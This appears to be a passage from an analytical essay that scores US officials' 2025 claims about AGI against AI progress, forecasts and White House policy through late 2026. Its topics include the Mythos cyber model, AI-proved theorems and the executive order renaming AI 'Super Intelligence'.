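All three explanations can also apply to the same person. GPT-5's test results ruled out the most extreme expectations, Altman's remarks made it respectable to doubt AGI, and the administration wanted to sell chips. Each could have made Krishnan more willing to post, and he may not have known which mattered most.

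A statement that went against a speaker's policy would reveal much more about what the speaker expected. If Sacks had said that AGI was near and needed stricter rules, or Buchanan had said that progress was stalling and the chip controls mattered less, policy aims could hardly have explained the statement. Neither is known to have said anything like this in 2025.

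## How the judgments of 2025 fared in 2026

David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan played down AGI after GPT-5's launch. AI progress in the sixteen months since, up to early December 2026, has mostly supported what Sacks wrote about takeoff and undermined what Krishnan wrote about AGI.

### Being right and being reasonable

Whether a forecast came true and whether it was reasonable are different questions. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain has made no mistake if it rains, because it should rain after one in ten such forecasts. A gambler who bets everything on one number has made a bad bet even if he wins. To judge whether an official's claim was reasonable, we can use only the evidence available when he made it. For claims made in August 2025, that includes METR's first estimate of GPT-5's time horizon, but not what AI did in 2026.

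Outcomes still help to show which forecaster to trust. Suppose that after GPT-5 one adviser gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving within five years, and another gave it 2%. If AGI arrives by August 2030, the first adviser will have given that outcome 12.5 times the probability that the second did. If it doesn't, the second will have given that outcome only about 1.3 times the probability that the first did. An adviser who gives AGI a very low probability therefore loses much more credibility if it arrives than they gain if it doesn't.

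Nobody can settle that forecast before 2030. Sacks and Krishnan also gave no probabilities, so we have to score their wording instead.

### Did one company pull away?

Sacks wrote that the leading models were clustering and that companies kept overtaking one another. Both were still true in late 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) that Google's model had taken first place on its index on 28 October. About three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was three points behind Fable on that index and level with it on another. That gap is small compared with the nine points by which Carbon had beaten Google's previous model.

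Sacks's argument in 2025 had a gap, because released models can hide a company's real lead. Some evidence about unreleased models came in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each used an internal model to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially longer to solve as it gets bigger. OpenAI released its work on 26 October, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's model had found the core algorithm for its refutation on 16 October, according to the company's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Neither company seems to have been far ahead of the other in private, at least in this kind of mathematics.

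The year 2026 has been a harder test of Sacks's claim than August 2025 was, because AI now does far more of the work of AI research. That gave a small lead a better chance of becoming a runaway one. None has so far, though one still could. Sacks was right about the sixteen months after his post, and he had good grounds for what he wrote.

### Was it ordinary engineering?

Sacks treated the improvement in AI models as normal technical progress rather than AI improving itself. Briefly's *David Sacks says the doomsday scenario of AI wiping out jobs* paraphrases him as seeing significant engineering progress in the models' quality, usability and price. That was a fair description in August 2025, and METR's assessment of GPT-5 supported it.

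By late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading developers' code and doing a growing share of their research. Jaffe and Sherburn measured one part of that research in *TasteVal* (2026). They gave eight open-ended AI research problems to 24 experts and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model had to design the experiments and draw conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt on each problem.

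The paper also found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At a steady rate, that is roughly a tenfold rise in ten months, which would make the best model at the start of that period only about a quarter as efficient as the experts' best attempts. Choosing good experiments matters a lot to a developer short of chips, because wasted experiments tie up the chips it has. But it is only one part of research, and eight problems is a small sample.

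Engineering and self-improvement have therefore become harder to tell apart, because models now help to design their successors, though people still run the companies and decide what to build. Mowshowitz thought that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down, but also that they might not. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts' view that superintelligence could come as soon as 2027, with AI speeding up research in a possible runaway loop. Sacks's description was reasonable when he wrote it but is now a poor guide to what comes next.

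His remark that people have to repeatedly direct AI and check its work has become outdated fastest in mathematics. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI. A month earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them with hardly any direction.

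OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in October 2026. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check, so the rest need checking by a person or another method. People also chose the problems, so Sacks's point that models don't set their own objectives still largely holds.

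DeepSeek's researchers predicted in 2025 that systems trained by reinforcement learning would surpass people at any task a computer can mark. Mathematics is unusually close to such a task, so AI's success on famous mathematical problems is weaker evidence about its ability in law, teaching or management than their fame might lead people to think. The *TasteVal* result is more relevant to those jobs because choosing which experiment to run requires judgment.

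### Was AGI imminent?

Krishnan called imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". If by "imminent" he meant "within a year", he was probably right, since most people who expected AGI soon still thought it had not arrived when that year ended.

*OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026) discusses whether AGI has already arrived. Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, thinks society may have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it, and that the biggest changes may come gradually. If he is correct, even the narrow version of Krishnan's claim proved wrong in under a year. Whether he is correct depends largely on how AGI is defined. A system that proves famous theorems but can't take over most office jobs doesn't meet the usual definition.

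The broad version of the claim, that AGI was far enough away to leave out of policy, has done much worse. These forecasts date from October and November 2026:

| Forecaster | Kind of system | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
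| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, researcher | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, researcher | Full automation | Median estimate of 2040 |

The Free Press Journal reported Hassabis's view in *‘It’s Soon’* (2026), and Digg reported Legg's in *Shane Legg gives ‘Minimal AGI’ before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Both men work for a company that sells AI. Their forecasts concern different systems. Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. The name "minimal AGI" suggests a much lower standard, so Legg's date isn't evidence that Hassabis's is too late.

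Patel's forecast is a good example of someone changing his mind in public, because he dated both views and explained the change. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his view. His earlier view concerned AI that surpasses the best human minds, while his new one concerns AI that matches them, which may explain part of the difference in dates.

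Erdil gave his longer forecast in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). An official could reasonably cite his median date of 2040 to defend a long timeline. But Erdil also gave a one-in-five chance of AI better than any human expert within little more than two years. That is a higher standard than AGI, and the probability is far too high to be consistent with "effectively proven wrong".

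An official who took Krishnan's phrase literally and put the chance of AGI at 2% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 91 to move to Legg's 65%. An official who had come down only to 25% would need a ratio of about 5.6, which a year of strong results could plausibly supply. Hardly any year could supply a ratio of 91, so the first official would probably still be underestimating AI at the end of 2026.

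Some of the progress was predictable from what METR had already published. Extending its long-run trend, a doubling every 196 days, from GPT-5's 138 minutes at launch to 5 December 2026 gives:

138 × 2^(485/196) ≈ 767 minutes, or nearly 13 hours

If the faster trend since 2024 is extended to late 2026, with the length of tasks that models can complete doubling every 109 days, it reaches about 50 hours. By then the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, broadly in line with the trend. Investment also kept growing, so a lack of money did not interrupt progress. Krishnan could have noticed that GPT-5 had not broken the trend without foreseeing what would happen with the Riemann hypothesis.

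Elon Musk suggested that AI could surpass human intelligence by the end of 2025, but it did not. In March 2025, Ben Buchanan expected extraordinarily capable systems within a couple of years, a vague forecast that looks accurate. It is too early to judge his doubt that full AGI would arrive within four years, or Peter Kyle's reported forecast for 2029. Dario Amodei's forecast of AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things runs until the end of 2027.

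### Mythos and the June order

The White House sounded much the same in January 2026 as it had the previous August. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks, speaking at the World Economic Forum that month, called the outlook of people who expect AI to do great harm a "self-inflicted injury" on America's part. He worried that Western countries were less optimistic about AI than others.

In April Anthropic released Claude Mythos to a restricted group of users. The model was so good at finding flaws in software that hackers could have used it to break into sensitive computer systems. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) explains that the company and the administration first tried to limit access. Experts soon realised that other developers, including some in China, had similar abilities or would before long. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate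 AI Power*, the model turned AI risk from theory into reality for many people.

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* contrasts the officials' new concern with JD Vance's February 2025 speech in Paris, where he said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The author, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, says it was then common for Trump officials to believe that people were dramatically overstating what AI could do. Mythos was evidence against that belief.

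On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government their most advanced models to test before release. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and officials had 60 days to develop classified tests for this. The tests measure how good a model is at cyber tasks, so a model could qualify without being close to AGI.

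The order was milder than an earlier version, which Trump had cancelled more than a week before because he thought it could hurt American competitiveness. According to an unnamed source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Sacks secured a 30-day testing period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory. Sacks, who was no longer AI czar by then, also joined a White House economic adviser in pushing for a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

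The order is still better evidence of what officials had learned than most of their statements in 2025. It came within two months of a new demonstration of AI's abilities, and it moved the administration slightly away from its policy of leaving developers alone. Officials who cared only about that policy would have had no reason to act. Even so, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by crediting America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to burden the industry with regulation.

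The new caution probably had causes other than Mythos. Klare also points to a dispute that began in February, when Anthropic wanted to stop the Pentagon from using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a "supply chain risk". Four days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum that requires rigorous testing of AI used for national security and lets the government end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy. Some of the caution was about who controls AI, which officials can worry about without expecting AGI soon.

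Mythos already existed, so officials had to respond to what it could do, whatever they expected of AI in 2030. None of this was a change in when they expected AGI. An official who still thought AGI was twenty years away would have had the same reason to want models like Mythos tested.

### Krishnan leaves and Sacks stays

On 6 June, the day of the memorandum, Krishnan announced that he would leave the White House at the end of the month. He called the job "the privilege of a lifetime" and gave no reason for leaving, according to Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). He said he wanted to help with "some of the large challenges facing America" related to AI. In these remarks he neither repeated nor withdrew his claim about imminent AGI. He had been working on a national framework for regulating AI, but that doesn't show when he expected AGI, because a government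 could want such a framework for existing models alone.

Sacks continued to dismiss the fears. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News in September 2026, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He is not known to have given a date for AGI since his August 2025 post, or said he was wrong to call it overhyped. His view of takeoff has largely held up, but his view of AGI has held up less well, because several forecasters now give AGI a good chance of arriving before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

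Patel had little to lose by changing his mind in public, and he had given a rough date to compare with his new one. Sacks, as an adviser, had said only that AGI was overhyped, so he had no date to revise, and changing his view publicly would give his opponents an argument for stricter rules. His silence is therefore weak evidence about what he now expects.

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". This might look like a complete reversal, but when Trump proposed the name at the United Nations a week earlier, he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc,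 2026) reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super", and that the order mentions no other consultation.

The order's reasons, quoted by Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, are that today's best systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and that as they improve they "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". Most of this describes what AI can already do. The only expectation is that AI will keep improving, with no rate, date or level of ability given. Almost anyone who works on AI would agree with that, including people who don't expect AGI until 2060.

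The order applies the name "Super Intelligence" to everything that federal law already calls AI, which is any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set. This includes spam filters and software that recommends films. The government has not claimed that superintelligence in the ordinary sense exists or will exist by any date. In *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Dickey described the immediate change as linguistic.

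The September order is therefore not a revision. It contains no timeline, and what it calls Super Intelligence has already been around for decades. It also can't reverse what Sacks wrote in August 2025, because the order is Trump's and Sacks was discussing AGI. Sacks was still calling fears about AI a panic in the month Trump signed the order.

The name "super intelligence" may be weak evidence that Trump expects a lot from AI. A president who thought AI had stalled would probably not call it super, but one who wanted to promote an American industry would choose the same name whatever he expected. Policy also changed little on the day the White House presented the order and an agreement with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance favoured working with the companies over regulating them.

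A new legal definition could make the label more specific. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until about 28 November, to propose one for Congress. No published proposal is known. If Kratsios kept the existing scope, SI would remain another word for AI. If he required a system to outperform human experts across most fields, officials' claims that a particular model qualified would be checkable. A forecast would still need a date or a probability. The law firm Wiley pointed out in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the scope of federal law stays the same until Congress changes it.

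Congress may not want to use the new term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said that from next year Congress would use it only for a model near or beyond superintelligence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy".

In December, federal agencies were using both "Super Intelligence" and "AI". Giella found that the State Department describes Pax Silica, a programme to secure supplies for the AI industry, as its main effort on Super Intelligence, but uses "AI" four times further down the same page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, and six of the 12 Office of Science projects in the announcement have "AI" in their names. Some of this mixture is unavoidable because the order does not change statutes, contracts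 or older documents.

Trump said on 4 December that "super" was "a much more accurate term" than "artificial". He added that it might sometimes be "too super", and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". He may have been expressing real concern about powerful AI or joking about the name. Later searches of American government documents for "super intelligence" will show a sudden increase in autumn 2026, but most of the results will be about the same chatbots, forecasting tools and research programmes that the agencies called AI in August.
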